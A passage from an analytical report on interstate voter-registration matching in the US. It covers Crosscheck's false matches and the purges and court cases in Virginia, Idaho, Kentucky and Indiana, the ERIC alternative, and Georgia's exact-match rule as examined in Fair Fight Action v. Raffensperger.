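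New Hampshire carried out the checks that the institute's cases lacked. The New Hampshire Secretary of State's *Interstate Voter Registration Data Crosscheck* (2018) describes officials' review of the 94,610 matches that Crosscheck sent the state after the 2016 election. In 4,579 of them, both registrations had a recorded vote. Officials ruled out all but 955 of those by comparing middle names, initials and suffixes. They then ruled out another 813 using a commercial records database, paper checklists from polling places and replies from other states. The 813 included 612 pairs of people with different Social Security numbers. The paper checklists also cleared up to 165 pairs in which a registration had no vote marked or an official had marked the wrong line.

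By May 2018, New Hampshire had 142 unresolved pairs and had referred 51 of them to the attorney general. Even if all 142 were double votes, they would amount to about 1 in 5,300 ballots cast in the state, though the check covered only states with 45% of the US population. Bill Gardner, the secretary of state, did not want to suggest that all 94,610 matches were illegal votes, according to NHPR's *After Exhaustive Investigations, N.H. Officials Find No Widespread Fraud in Recent Elections*.

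People who consider double voting a serious threat reply that elections can turn on very few votes. Hans von Spakovsky, a member of Pence's commission, made this argument in the Heritage Foundation commentary *New Report Exposes Thousands of Illegal Votes in 2016 Election* (2017), citing the 537 votes that decided the 2000 presidential election. The 2,200 duplicate voters in Florida are about four times that margin. To change such a result, they would have to favor one candidate by at least 62% to 38% if the Florida ballot was always the illegal one, or 74% to 26% if the illegal ballot was in the other state half the time. Double votes could still decide a very close race, but their total number is a poor guide to how likely that is.

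Crosscheck found some real double voters. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2019) announced the state's first conviction from the 2016 list. The man had sworn that he wasn't voting in any other state. He received a suspended six-month sentence, a $2,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, and lost his right to vote in New Hampshire. The Heritage Foundation's *Election Fraud Cases* lists another man, who pleaded guilty to voting in both Massachusetts and New Hampshire in 2016. Investigators can use records of who voted to pursue such cases after an election, without cancelling the registrations of everyone else on the list.

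## How states used Crosscheck lists, and what registrars and courts found

Goel and colleagues estimated that cancelling the older registration in every matched pair would put about 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented. In practice, states used the lists differently. Virginia and Ada County, Idaho, cancelled registrations, New Hampshire used its list to look for double votes, and Indiana tried to make cancellation compulsory.

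### From four states to 28

Crosscheck began in 2005 as an agreement among Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska. The early version was largely manual, according to the MIT Election Lab. The Iowa secretary of state's computer department hosted it, and staff wrote database queries to find matches. By 2012 the program no longer compared middle names.

The states still sent middle names, along with suffixes, home addresses, registration dates, whether each person had voted in the last general election and, where state law allowed, the SSN4. None of these affected whether Crosscheck reported a match, but officials could use them afterwards to decide whether the match was right.

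*Annual Report on Voter Registration List Maintenance Activities* (Palmer, Riemer and Davis, 2014) describes Crosscheck's yearly routine as Virginia's State Board of Elections experienced it. Every January, each state uploaded its whole voter roll to a server. Staff in Kansas compared the rolls and sent each state a file of its matches, with the dates of activity in both states. Kansas charged nothing, and membership grew quickly under Kris Kobach, who became Kansas secretary of state in 2011. The 2013 comparison covered about 84.9 million records from 22 states, and 28 states took part in 2014.

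The 2014 comparison produced 6,951,484 matches. *Nearly 7 Million Americans Registered to Vote in More Than One State* (Ward, 2014) reported this as a count of people, which is too high. In Iowa's list for the same year, 30% of the pairs with both SSN4s known were two different people, and anyone registered in three states would have appeared in more than one match.

Crosscheck ended because of how Kansas handled the data, and its matching errors had little to do with it. In 2017, public records requests revealed that the program kept its files on an insecure server and that staff had emailed usernames and simple, seldom-changed passwords. The names, birthdates and partial Social Security numbers of 945 voters became public, and the Department of Homeland Security audited the program. Kobach promised to fix the security but would not concede there was a problem. Kansas ran no comparison in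 2018.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Kansas sued, arguing that the state's careless handling of a Crosscheck file had violated voters' right to privacy. Kobach's successor, Scott Schwab, settled the case in December 2019 and agreed to suspend the program until it had proper safeguards. About a dozen states had already withdrawn. Crosscheck was still dormant in October 2025.

### The case for Crosscheck

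Kobach's office and the officials who used Crosscheck treated a match as a lead for states to verify. The New Hampshire Secretary of State quotes the program's 2017 participation guide, which left each state to process its results under its own laws and did not require anyone to act on them. The guide warned that "a significant number of apparent double votes are false positives" and attributed many of these to poll-book mistakes and confusion between fathers and sons with the same name.

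On this view, a false match harms nobody unless an official acts on it without checking. The Government Accountability Office interviewed election officials in five states about six data sources, including Crosscheck and postal records. The officials said each source made the rolls more accurate despite its limitations, but answers from five states can't be generalized to the whole country.

Many of the duplicates were real, as the SSN4s on Iowa's lists show. New Hampshire had separate evidence that its roll was out of date. In December 2017, officials compared it with postal records and found 32,723 voters who had reported a permanent move out of the state within the previous four years.

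The argument that Crosscheck only supplied leads depends on states checking those leads, which took a lot of work. New Hampshire's review took 817 hours, and the guide acknowledged that some states might not have the staff to process their results in a given year. Crosscheck also went beyond supplying leads by recommending that states cancel the older registration in some pairs.

### Virginia in 2013

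Virginia joined Crosscheck in December 2012 and received 308,579 possible duplicates early the next year. The state board reduced the list before sending it to local registrars. It set aside all matches with Florida, Michigan, Missouri and South Dakota, more than a quarter of the total, because those states had not supplied Social Security data. It also looked for voters whose latest activity was in Virginia, which suggested that they had moved to the state or returned to it. About 80,000 records remained in which the first name, last name, birthdate and last four digits of the Social Security number matched.

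These figures show that the board considered only about a quarter of the matches safe to act on. Critics of Crosscheck have used them to claim that about 75% of its matches were false, but that doesn't follow, because the board had no SSN4s to check for the four states it set aside, and some of the other matches it dropped may have been real duplicates of people who lived in Virginia.

Most of the 80,000 matches were probably correct. While the board was still working on the data, registrars cancelled 23,222 of the registrations through their normal procedures, for example because the voter had asked them to or an official in another state had written. Another 30,251 were already inactive. Two-thirds of the records therefore had some other sign that the voter had moved, which supports the defenders' claim that the duplicates were real. Crosscheck's main contribution was to flag about 27,000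 active voters whom Virginia might not otherwise have noticed, and who were the most likely of the 80,000 to turn up and vote.

The board sent the remaining 57,293 names, active and inactive, to local registrars and told them to review the list and act on it. Registrars had removed 38,870 people by Election Day in November 2013 and 41,637 by December 26.

Larry Haake, the registrar of Chesterfield County, near Richmond, refused to cancel any registrations before the election. He had examined 1,000 names and found that at least 170 should not have been on the list, according to the Brennan Center. By Haake's account, reported in the liberal news site ThinkProgress, Donald Palmer, the state board's secretary and the first author of its report, urged the county's electoral board to overrule him, but the board supported him. Two conservative groups also threatened to sue.

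Haake's final count appears in an article by Ward, in *Chesterfield registrar scrubs voter list, rips critics*. Of the 2,261 names that the county had received:

- 1,260 were already inactive
- 468 were eligible for cancellation
- 174 had registered in Chesterfield more recently than in the other state

These add up to 1,902, leaving 359 names unexplained in the article. Haake's earlier figure of 17% probably refers to the 1,001 people who were not already inactive, since 174 is 17% of 1,001. The 174 are less than 8% of the whole list. The true number of errors may be larger, because Haake said the groups would have had him cancel "hundreds" of properly registered voters, many of whom voted that November. If the 359 unexplained names also belonged on the roll, more than half of the active voters on Chesterfield's list were there by mistake.

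The state board's check of registration dates should have caught the 174. Their SSN4s had matched, so they were probably real duplicates whose moves the list had reversed. The Brennan Center suggests that such reversals were a major source of error across the state. It also reports that registrars elsewhere found error rates of about 10%, and that at least 11,000 people on the list were still registered on Election Day because officials suspected mistakes. Prince William County's registrar, by contrast, told ThinkProgress that only a few of its 2,750 names were wrong, though the office had just begun its review.

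The Democratic Party asked a federal court to block the removals. Wiley (2013) reports in *38,000 Voters Removed from Virginia's Voter Rolls* that the judge refused on October 18, less than three weeks before the election. The race for attorney general then went to a recount, with the Democrat ahead by 907 votes. Von Spakovsky's argument that a few illegal votes can decide an election applies equally to a few hundred wrongful removals.

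In the same year, Virginia compared its roll directly with Washington, DC's and found about 3,718 people registered in both. Because the election was near, the board marked some of these records for confirmation instead of cancelling them. Those voters could still vote if they gave further details and signed a statement that they were eligible.

Edgardo Cortés, who became Virginia's elections commissioner in 2014, later defended the state's use of Crosscheck in the Richmond Free Press. He said Virginia had added safeguards since 2013. In one later year, the state received about 330,000 matches and found only about 10% of them valid after a confirmation process. The low figure supports his claim that Virginia was careful, but it also means the state had to discard about 90% of the matches it received from Crosscheck that year.

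### Ada County, Idaho, in 2014

Officials in Ada County, Idaho, which includes Boise, skipped the checks. In August 2014, during Idaho's first year in Crosscheck, the county found 3,243 of its 202,515 voters on the list. It sent them letters saying that they appeared to have registered more recently in another state and that it had cancelled their Idaho registrations, according to the press release in the Boise Guardian's *Ada Disenfranchises About 765 Voters By Mistake* (2014).

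The voters who complained included a school superintendent, a radio personality and a former US attorney, according to a newspaper report excerpted on Election Law Blog. Officials then discovered that workers had not compared middle names or SSN4s before cancelling the registrations, as Boise State Public Radio's *Ada County Mistakenly Revokes Voter Registrations* (2014) explains. The county concluded that it had wrongly cancelled the registrations of 765 people, or 24% of those who received letters. A similar share of the checkable pairs on Iowa's 2012 list, 26%, were two different people.

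The county made the cancellations even though it had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Chris Rich, the county clerk, apologized and said that the office was reinstating the voters immediately, but he continued to support the project. His reaction fits the defenders' view that the fault lay in how the county used the list. But when a program relies on thousands of local offices to do an extra check, some offices will sometimes forget to do it.

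Idaho's voters also had less legal protection than most. The state is exempt from the NVRA because it lets people register on Election Day, so the federal notice and waiting period did not apply. Election Day registration also lets a wrongly cancelled voter register again at the polls if they have the required documents. Voters learned what had happened from the letters, which is how the county discovered its mistake about ten weeks before the election.

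### New Hampshire's review

New Hampshire is exempt from the NVRA for the same reason, but its officials used their 2017 list only to look for double votes. For ordinary list maintenance, they suggested that future matches might help them choose which voters to send a letter asking whether they still lived in the state. Even under this cautious approach, a voter who did not answer within 30 days would come off the roll.

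Officials could rule out most of the apparent double votes with information that Crosscheck already held. Of the 4,579 pairs with two recorded votes, they eliminated 3,621, or 79%, because the middle names or initials differed. Crosscheck's original rule, which required middle names to match, would have excluded all of these pairs.

Restoring that rule would also have missed some real duplicates. Crosscheck could instead have kept the looser rule and marked pairs with conflicting middle names as doubtful, but it left each state to check for those conflicts.

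New Hampshire officials called the review valuable because they previously had no answer for people who asked whether residents were also voting in other states. A list with many false matches was acceptable for that purpose because officials had time to examine the cases and nobody lost a registration in the meantime.

### Kentucky in 2006 and the "10 percent error rate"

Kentucky's match with South Carolina and Tennessee raised the legal question that later decided the Indiana cases. South Carolina ran the matching program, which compared nine fields, including full Social Security numbers, gender, registration dates and the date each person last voted. When Kentucky checked the results, it found that the Social Security numbers differed in some supposedly exact matches, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief* (2006) that Project Vote, a voter registration group, filed with two other organizations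 to oppose the removals.

Kentucky cancelled the 8,105 registrations on April 10 and 11, 2006, because each voter had a newer registration in another state. The state gave them no notice, and the primary was 35 days away. The "10 percent error rate" that the MIT Election Lab reports comes from the 259 voters who came to vote anyway.

The MIT Election Lab does not explain how the 10% figure was calculated. The 259 wrongly removed voters who came to the primary were 3.2% of all removals, and that is the figure the evidence supports. Dividing 259 by one state's matches doesn't give 10% either, since the result is 12.3% for the 2,110 people matched with South Carolina and 4.3% for the 5,995 matched with Tennessee. The 10% may include an adjustment for turnout, but that is only a guess. If about 32% of the wrongly removed voters came to the primary, there would have been about 810 wrongful removals,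 or 10% of the total.

Kentucky's attorney general sued the State Board of Elections and the secretary of state on May 9. State and federal law both allowed officials to remove a voter at the voter's request, and the board argued that registering in another state amounted to such a request. On May 11, the federal Election Assistance Commission issued a letter supporting the board's reading. The commission relied on a passage in the NVRA's legislative history that counted registering in another jurisdiction as a request.

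Project Vote and its allies replied that a request has to come from the voter, and that Kentucky had only inferred one by comparing databases. They also pointed out that only two or three states had electronic voter databases when Congress passed the NVRA in 1993, so legislators could hardly have been thinking of mass matching.

On October 2, 2006, the court granted in part the attorney general's request for judgment, according to Election Law @ Moritz's *Commonwealth of Kentucky, Office of the Attorney General v. Commonwealth of Kentucky*. It ordered Kentucky to restore the voters, though it found no malicious or partisan intent. The court described interstate matching as innovative but said the method needed improvement before states used it.

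### Indiana's law and the Seventh Circuit

Until 2017, an Indiana county that learned of a possible duplicate registration had to determine whether the two records belonged to the same person, whether the registration in the other state was newer, and whether the voter had authorized the cancellation of any earlier registration. If the voter had not authorized this, the county had to send a notice and wait, as the NVRA requires.

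A 2017 Indiana law, Act 442, removed the third question and the notice. The state's election division gave each Crosscheck match points for the fields that agreed and sent those that scored above a set threshold to the counties. If county officials decided that both records belonged to the same person and that the other registration was newer, they had to cancel the Indiana registration. The voter received no warning and had no chance to object. The bill had support from both parties, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit*.

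The Indiana NAACP, the League of Women Voters of Indiana and Common Cause Indiana challenged the law. A district judge blocked it in June 2018, before the state could apply it to the midterm elections. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Indiana, upheld that order in *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson* (2019).

The court began with the text of the NVRA, which lets a state skip the notice and waiting period for a voter who has moved only if the voter confirms the move in writing. Indiana treated the newer registration as that confirmation. The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit blocks Indiana voter purge law* quotes Chief Judge Diane Wood's objection that the state was making one piece of information do "double-duty", as both the reason to suspect a move and the proof of it. If the same information could serve as both, the notice procedure would have no purpose.

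Indiana also argued, as Kentucky had, that registering elsewhere was a request for removal. The judges disagreed, giving the example of a woman who takes a job in Kansas, registers there at once and then returns to Indiana before the election because the job doesn't work out. She is registered in both states but still has the right to vote in Indiana. The judges added that the state had confused double registration, which most states do not forbid, with double voting, which nearly all make a crime.

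The Heritage Foundation's *Bizarre Federal Court Ruling Halts Indiana Efforts to Clean Up Voter Rolls* criticized the judges for going to "extraordinary lengths" to find reasons somebody might need two registrations. The example may be unusual, but the general problem is hard to dismiss, because in the Iowa data 21% of people with two registrations and one vote had voted on the earlier registration. A notice would give such voters a chance to correct the record.

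In 2020, Indiana replaced Act 442 with Act 334, which ended the state's participation in Crosscheck. The new law set up the Indiana Data Enhancement Association (IDEA), through which Indiana would collect other states' voter rolls and do the matching itself. It restored the third question about the voter's authorization, but it also required counties to treat any written notice forwarded by the state election division as confirmation that the voter had asked for cancellation, even without the voter's signature.

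In *League of Women Voters of Ind v. Holli Sullivan* (2021), the Seventh Circuit called IDEA "functionally identical to Crosscheck" and held that federal law overrode the clause. The state argued that the clause was ambiguous and that a court could read it as applying only when the election division held a signed authorization. The judges found no such limit in the text. They noted that IDEA collected voter lists, which do not include signed forms, and that only ten states, including Indiana, ask new voters to authorize cancellation of an old registration.

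Indiana won the right to cancel a registration at once when another state forwards the voter's signed authorization. For example, a voter in Michigan can sign a registration form that authorizes the cancellation of any earlier registration. If Michigan forwards that form, Indiana may act on it because the request comes from the voter. The court also let Indiana keep the rest of its procedure, in which counties send a notice when they have no authorization.

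The judges objected to Indiana removing voters without contacting them, and said they were not criticizing the state for taking part in Crosscheck. Neither ruling depended on how often Crosscheck was wrong. Indiana's law would have failed in court even if the database had never confused two people, because a correct match does not show that the voter has moved for good or wants to leave the roll.

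### Why these cases do not give a national rate

Officials removed eligible voters because of interstate matches. Ada County admitted doing so, and some of the voters removed in Kentucky came to the polls. These cases cannot show how often this happened across the country, partly because their percentages measure different things. Chesterfield's registrar found that 17% of the active voters on a list were there by mistake, and he had cancelled none of them. Ada County reversed 24% of its cancellations. In Kentucky, 3.2% of the removed voters came to the polls in one low-profile election.

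They are also cases that came to light because something went wrong. Ada County discovered its error when voters complained, but a wrongly removed voter who didn't plan to vote that year might never have noticed. Offices that checked their lists properly had nothing to report. Some states may have done nothing with their matches. Ward, whose 2014 article was sympathetic to Crosscheck, noted that states did not routinely use the data to remove people. Multiplying any local error rate by the seven million matches of 2014 would therefore greatly exaggerate the number of wrongful removals.

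A reliable error rate would need a complete list of the people removed and a way to find out which were still eligible. Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Measuring Mistakes*, did this for Ohio, which published the names of 158,857 voters it planned to remove in 2024. They found that the state was wrong about at least 1% of them, and possibly 1.5%, or roughly 1,600 to 2,400 people who had to act to stay registered. In Warren and Girard the error rate was 7% to 9%, which shows how misleading a figure from a single town can be. These figures cover one state's routine list maintenance, so they don't give an error rate for Crosscheck.

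### ERIC, the alternative with more data

The Electronic Registration Information Center, or ERIC, offered states a more accurate way to compare voter rolls while Crosscheck was still growing. The nonprofit Pew Charitable Trusts developed the idea, and seven states founded ERIC in 2012. Virginia, one of the founders, belonged to both programs for several years.

ERIC compares driver's license records as well as voter rolls. Before sending its records, each state runs the Social Security and license numbers through a hash function, which turns each number into a scrambled string that is very hard to reverse. The same number always produces the same string, so ERIC can tell that two records share a number without seeing it. ERIC gives each match a confidence score. In Palmer and colleagues' example, a score of 100% means that the name, birthdate and last four digits of the Social Security number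 agree exactly.

The license records also help with the problem that affected Haake's 174 voters. They include the dates of people's dealings with the license office, which can show who has moved most recently and in which direction. States send new data at least every 60 days. Crosscheck ran only once a year, so a registrar who acted on the list in October was using January data.

ERIC is more accurate but costs more. Members pay a joining fee and annual dues, and must contact at least 95% of the people whom ERIC identifies as eligible but unregistered, or as having outdated records. When Virginia wrote to about 1.3 million unregistered people in 2012, about 46,000 of them registered between the mailing and the deadline, although some would have done so anyway. New Hampshire could not join because its law barred it from sharing the license data that ERIC requires.

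By April 2025, ERIC had identified about 13.5 million people who had moved between member states, but its membership had fallen from 33 states in 2022 to 24 states and the District of Columbia. Virginia, Florida, Ohio and Texas were among the states that left. Several of the departing states have since signed agreements to compare rolls with Alabama, which started its own database in 2023. Little information is available about how that database matches voters or how often it is wrong.

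## Georgia's exact-match rule: the records and the trial

Unlike Crosscheck, Georgia's rule caught eligible people when their records wrongly failed to match. The comparison stayed much the same from 2007 on, but the state repeatedly changed what happened to people who failed it. Many disputes about the rule arise because people are describing different versions of it.

### How an application failed

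The fullest account of the process is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Memorandum of Decision* (2022), which decided the main lawsuit over the rule. A county worker typed each paper application into the state's registration system. Every day, the secretary of state's office sent the new applications to the Department of Driver Services. The department checked license and state ID numbers itself and sent applications that gave only the last four digits of a Social Security number to HAVV, the Social Security Administration's verification service.

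To match the license records, an application needed the same license number, birthdate and first twenty characters of the last name, plus the same SSN4 if the applicant had given one. If the department couldn't find the license number, it tried the other fields without it. It also compared the first twenty characters of the first name until sometime after 2017, when, at the secretary of state's request, it began comparing only the first initial, so that "Kate" could match "Katherine". The change doesn't help applicants who go by a name with a different initial, such as the ruling's example of a Jonathan William Smith who registers as Billy Smith.

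Software made the decision, and the only possible results were a match or a mismatch. A hyphen or apostrophe that appeared on only one record could cause a mismatch. Katherine O'Neill would have failed because of the apostrophe in her name. The secretary of state's office admitted that bad handwriting or a clerk's typing error could also cause a failure, so the mistake was not always the applicant's.

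People who registered at a license office matched automatically, because their details came from the same file used for the check. Applicants who gave no number skipped the check and could still register. Most of the mistakes therefore affected people who filled in a paper form and supplied a number.

The department also checked citizenship. Noncitizens living legally in Georgia can get a "limited-term" license, and the department records that they are not citizens. It doesn't learn that someone has become a citizen unless that person tells it. A new citizen who registered to vote with an old license number could therefore fail the check even if the name, birthdate and number all matched.

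### What the auditors found in HAVV

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Accuracy of the Help America Vote Verification Program Responses* (2009) examined the 7.7 million requests that states sent to HAVV in fiscal year 2008. HAVV returned "no match" for 31% of them, compared with between 6% and 15% for three other Social Security checks, which employers and license offices use.

Those three checks use the full nine-digit Social Security number, so they can tolerate small errors in a name or birthdate. HAVV uses only four digits, which up to 40,000 people may share, so it requires the full first name, last name and birthdate to match exactly. It would reject "Mary Simth" for Mary Smith, "Greg" for Gregory, and "Mary Jones-Smith" for a woman whose Social Security record says Mary Smith, all of which the other checks would accept.

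Name problems account for only a small part of the 31%, however. The auditors attributed about 83,000 failures to errors in first or last names and 65,000 to compound names, together about 6% of the 2.4 million. The rest could include mistyped numbers, wrong birthdates and invented details.

Some people would have failed no matter how carefully they filled in the form. When the agency moved its records from computer cards to tape in 1972, it marked about 4 million that had certain inconsistencies. HAVV's designers later set it to return "no match" for every marked record. A database change in October 2007 accidentally removed the marks, and the agency restored them by April 2008. As a result, at least 356 applicants matched at first and later failed with the same details.

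HAVV's error rate, as distinct from its no-match rate, is unknown because the agency had never tested the system's accuracy and had no way to send it sample data. Nevada's requests failed 96% of the time, which suggests a fault in how the state sent its data, and without Nevada the national no-match rate falls to about 24%. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's follow-up report, *Monitoring Controls for the Help America Vote Verification Program* (2010), found that about 32% of the 2008 transactions were repeats, which would inflate the no-match rate if states mostly resubmitted failed applications.

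The high mismatch rates continued. FCW's *Many US voter identities don't match SSA data* (2011) reported that 39% of about a million new voters checked in early 2011 failed to match, including about 90% in California.

Georgia sent almost 2 million requests in 2008, more than any other state. About 266,000 of them, or 14%, failed, which was less than half the national rate. Ryan Germany, general counsel in the secretary of state's office, later testified that he thought the error rate for the Social Security match was "20 or 30 percent", which seemed to him "pretty ridiculous".

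### From the first version to the 2017 law

Georgia used to require a full Social Security number from everyone who registered to vote, which exempted the state from the federal matching requirement. A federal court ended that practice in the mid-2000s, and in March 2007 the secretary of state and the license agency signed an agreement to compare records.

At the time, the Voting Rights Act required Georgia and some other states to get approval, called preclearance, from the Justice Department or a federal court before they changed their election rules. Georgia started matching without preclearance. On October 27, 2008, eight days before the presidential election, a federal court held that the state needed approval for the matching.

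The Justice Department refused to approve Georgia's matching system in 2009. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2021), an earlier ruling in the same lawsuit, the department cited testimony that swapping one digit of a license number could produce a mismatch in every field. The department also found that the system had flagged thousands of eligible citizens, and that Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants were more likely than white applicants to be among them.

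Georgia then promised that officials would monitor the results daily and notify applicants promptly, and in August 2010 the department withdrew its objection. Peyton McCrary, a historian who testified for the plaintiffs in the later lawsuit, said experts found that Georgia had not kept its promise of close monitoring. The approval requirement ended in 2013, when the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which states it covered.

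Under this version, a mismatch put the application into pending status and the county sent a letter. If the applicant did not correct the problem within 40 days, the state cancelled the application. The state cancelled almost 35,000 applications this way between July 2013 and July 2016, according to figures reposted by ZNetwork. Black applicants had submitted 63.6% of them and white applicants 13.6%.

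Civil rights groups sued in September 2016, and the state settled in February 2017. According to the plaintiffs' announcement, carried by Common Dreams (2017), Georgia had restored more than 42,000 people to the rolls. The settlement gave applicants unlimited time to fix a mismatch. Later that year, the legislature passed House Bill 268, which kept exact matching and set a 26-month deadline.

These cancelled applications are the strongest evidence that exact matching kept people off the rolls, but they don't show how many votes were lost. Some applicants may have registered again, and others may not have planned to vote or may have been ineligible. Still, 40 days was a short time for anyone who registered shortly before an election to receive a letter, understand it and find the right document.

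### The pending list of 2018

By July 4, 2018, about 51,000 applications were pending because of a mismatch, according to the Campaign Legal Center, which represented people challenging the rule. In October, a month before the election for governor, news reports put the number at about 53,000. Brian Kemp, the Republican candidate, was also the secretary of state, and his office ran the matching. His Democratic opponent, Stacey Abrams, had founded a voting-rights group.

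An internal review by the secretary of state's office in 2018 found that about 70% of the applicants whose details had failed to match were Black. A Reuters analysis, excerpted by Election Law Blog, also found that Black voters were on the list at a far higher rate than white voters. Both the state and its critics attributed this to Black applicants using paper forms more often, while white applicants more often registered online. They disagreed about whether applicants or the officials typing in the forms made the mistakes, but applicants had to correct them in either case.

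Some people on the list had not failed an exact match. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found applications with hyphenated names, two last names or mismatched birthdates, but also some with incomplete addresses or missing signatures. That may be why the newspaper later gave a lower figure, reporting that exact match had flagged nearly 47,000 registrations before the 2018 election, about 70% of them from Black residents. ProPublica's *Nearly 47,000 Voter Registrations Still Flagged Under Georgia’s “Exact Match” Law*, part of its coverage of the 2020 elections, gives the same number for a later date.

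Pending applicants had no precinct card, and some learned of the problem only when they called the county. The state maintained that they could still vote by showing photo identification at the polls, perhaps after a short delay while the poll manager updated the record. The plaintiffs disputed that it worked this way in practice. The 53,000 pending applicants were therefore at risk of losing a vote, and there is no reliable count of how many did.

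### The 2019 law

In April 2019, Kemp, by then governor, signed House Bill 316. Applicants whose identity details do not match now join the roll as active voters, with a mark that means "missing ID required", and get a letter explaining what to bring. At the polls they can show the photo identification that Georgia requires of everyone or, when they vote for the first time, a document such as a utility bill or bank statement. Without either, they can cast a provisional ballot. If they vote by mail without having shown identification, their ballot is provisional and they have three days to supply the identification.

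| Version | After an identity mismatch | If the applicant did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2017 settlement | Application pending | Cancelled after 40 days |
| 2017 law | Application pending | Rejected after 26 months |
| Since April 2019 | Registered, but marked "missing ID required" | Stays registered; must show identification to vote |

The software could still make the same mistakes, but the default rule had changed, so Katherine O'Neill would be on the roll even if she never opened the letter. Some news coverage has missed this change. Democracy Docket's *Georgia Judge Upholds Voting Practices Challenged by Fair Fight and Others*, about the 2022 ruling, reported that any discrepancy led to denial of the form.

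### Fair Fight Action v. Raffensperger

Three weeks after Abrams lost the 2018 election, her organization Fair Fight Action and another advocacy group sued the secretary of state and the State Election Board. Four churches later joined the suit. The trial ran from April to June 2022, with more than 50 witnesses. On September 30, Judge Steve Jones ruled for the state on every claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fair Fight Action v. Raffensperger* records that he ordered the plaintiffs to pay $231,303.71 for copies and transcripts.

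Kenneth Mayer, the plaintiffs' main expert on matching, analyzed the state's voter files. In January 2020, 60,477 registered voters had the "missing ID required" mark, and 69.4% of them were Black. The mark applied to 2.03% of Black registered voters and 0.19% of white ones. Voters lose the mark once they show identification, so the count leaves out people who had already cleared it.

Mayer also found that pending rates in counties with similar populations could differ by more than a factor of ten. He took this as a sign of uneven office practices, which fits the view that clerks made many of the mistakes. Under cross-examination he agreed that differences in the number of mailed applications could also explain the gap, and that he didn't know why any particular person had failed the match.

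The state offered two reasons for the mark. Chris Harvey, the former elections director, said it stopped people from registering "a bunch of alias people" and voting under those names. Germany said it told poll workers which first-time voters could use a utility bill or similar document instead of photo identification, as federal law allows. The state's lawyers added that flagged voters faced no real burden, since everyone who votes in person has to show identification.

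That last argument also weakens the first, because if every in-person voter must show identification, the mark adds little protection against someone voting at the polls under an alias. The mark matters more for mail ballots, but a person inventing a voter could easily avoid it by leaving the number blank. Harvey testified that voter fraud was not a significant problem that he knew of, and earlier in the trial he had been unable to tell the judge why the state needed the mark. Jones gave more weight to his later answer and noted that, under appeals court precedent, a state may act to deter fraud without first showing that any has occurred.

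Jones found that the state's interests in preventing fraud and complying with federal law outweighed the burden on the right to vote. He called that burden "relatively low" because the plaintiffs had not presented direct evidence that the mark had confused or delayed any voter or stopped anyone from voting.

The racial discrimination claims under the Constitution required proof of intent. Jones accepted Mayer's finding that the flags fell overwhelmingly on voters of color. He also found that the state had known this and that less strict kinds of matching were available, and he counted both facts in the plaintiffs' favor. But he did not find that officials had adopted the rule because of its effect on Black voters. The Justice Department's approval in 2010 weighed against finding such intent.

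Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act does not require proof of intent, so the size of the disparity mattered more there. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court had said a policy that works for at least 98% of the voters it applies to is unlikely to make an election system unequally open. Jones noted that 97.97% of Black registered voters did not have the mark, and called the disparity minimal.

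The 2.03% figure depends on the comparison group. Many registered voters had never gone through the check, because they registered at a license office or before 2007. Among people who applied on paper with a number, arguably the voters the rule applies to, the share with the mark must have been higher, and Georgia would probably have missed the 98% standard by more.

Black voters were about eleven times as likely as white voters to have the mark. The ratio is the right number for comparing how the rule's errors affected Black and white voters, but it doesn't show how many people the rule affected. The Supreme Court has warned against this kind of ratio because two tiny rates can differ by a large multiple.

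### What the missing witness does and does not prove

The best-known part of the case became the finding that nobody had shown that a voter was unable to vote. That finding covered only the identity check in its 2019 form. Carlos del Rio testified that he had trouble at the polls in November 2018, apparently because the voter roll and his license spelled his last name differently. Jones set this aside because it happened before the new law. The finding also did not cover the cancellations of 2013 to 2016.

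The absence of a witness is evidence that the 2019 version did not turn away many voters who brought identification. Fair Fight had gathered reports from more than 3,000 voters, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and had lawyers and more than three years to find a witness. The state had held several elections in 2020 with tens of thousands of marked voters on the roll. If the mark had turned away hundreds of people who brought identification, the plaintiffs would probably have found some of them. The lack of a witness is also what one would expect if the law worked as intended, since a marked voter who shows a license can vote like anyone else.

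In 2021, Jones declined to rule for the state before trial, partly because the plaintiffs had evidence of one marked voter who could not vote on Election Day. At trial, the plaintiffs called no voter to testify about the mark.

But a lawsuit is a poor way to measure how often voters are harmed. Jones decided that the plaintiffs had not proved a burden, which does not mean that no voter was harmed. People who stayed home because they misread the letter might never have known that a matching rule was involved, or contacted a voting-rights group. Mayer thought the letter gave the impression that its recipients were not registered, but he admitted that he had done no research in Georgia since the 2019 law on whether it confused anyone.

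Interviews with a random sample of marked voters could have put an upper limit on the harm. If researchers had interviewed 300 of them and found nobody who had lost a vote because of the mark, they could have said with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%, or about 600 of the 60,477. They could also have compared the turnout of marked and unmarked people who applied on paper at the same time, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

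The 2019 law probably removed most of the risk that an identity mismatch would prevent someone from voting, but it did not make the matching more accurate.

### False matches in the same trial

The same case included evidence of the opposite error, matching a voter to someone else's record. Georgia bars people from voting until they complete a felony sentence, and each month its software compares the voter roll with lists of people serving one. A match counts against the voter, as in Crosscheck. The software ranks possible matches from "tight" to "loose", and the loosest rule requires only the same last name, birthdate, race and gender. County officials decide which matches are correct.

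In 2017, the secretary of state's office dropped a rule that matched records using only the birthdate and the last four digits of the Social Security number, because it produced too many false positives. There are 250 million possible combinations of the two, so comparing 6.8 million voters with a list of 100,000 people would produce about 2,700 coincidental matches even if every combination were equally common.

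The trial evidence showed that counties had wrongly cancelled the registrations of at least four voters as felons without advance notice. Jones rejected this claim too, because the plaintiffs had not proved that the secretary of state caused the errors.

### Citizenship flags

The 2019 law did not change the process for applicants listed as noncitizens in the license records. Their applications stayed pending, and they had 26 months to prove their citizenship with a document such as a passport, birth certificate or naturalization certificate. They could show the document at the polls and vote, or cast a provisional ballot and prove their citizenship afterwards.

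A coalition of civil rights groups won part of that protection in another lawsuit, filed in 2018. That November, shortly before the election, Judge Eleanor Ross found that the state's system placed a severe burden on these applicants. She ordered Georgia to let them cast a regular ballot if they showed proof of citizenship to a poll manager or deputy registrar.

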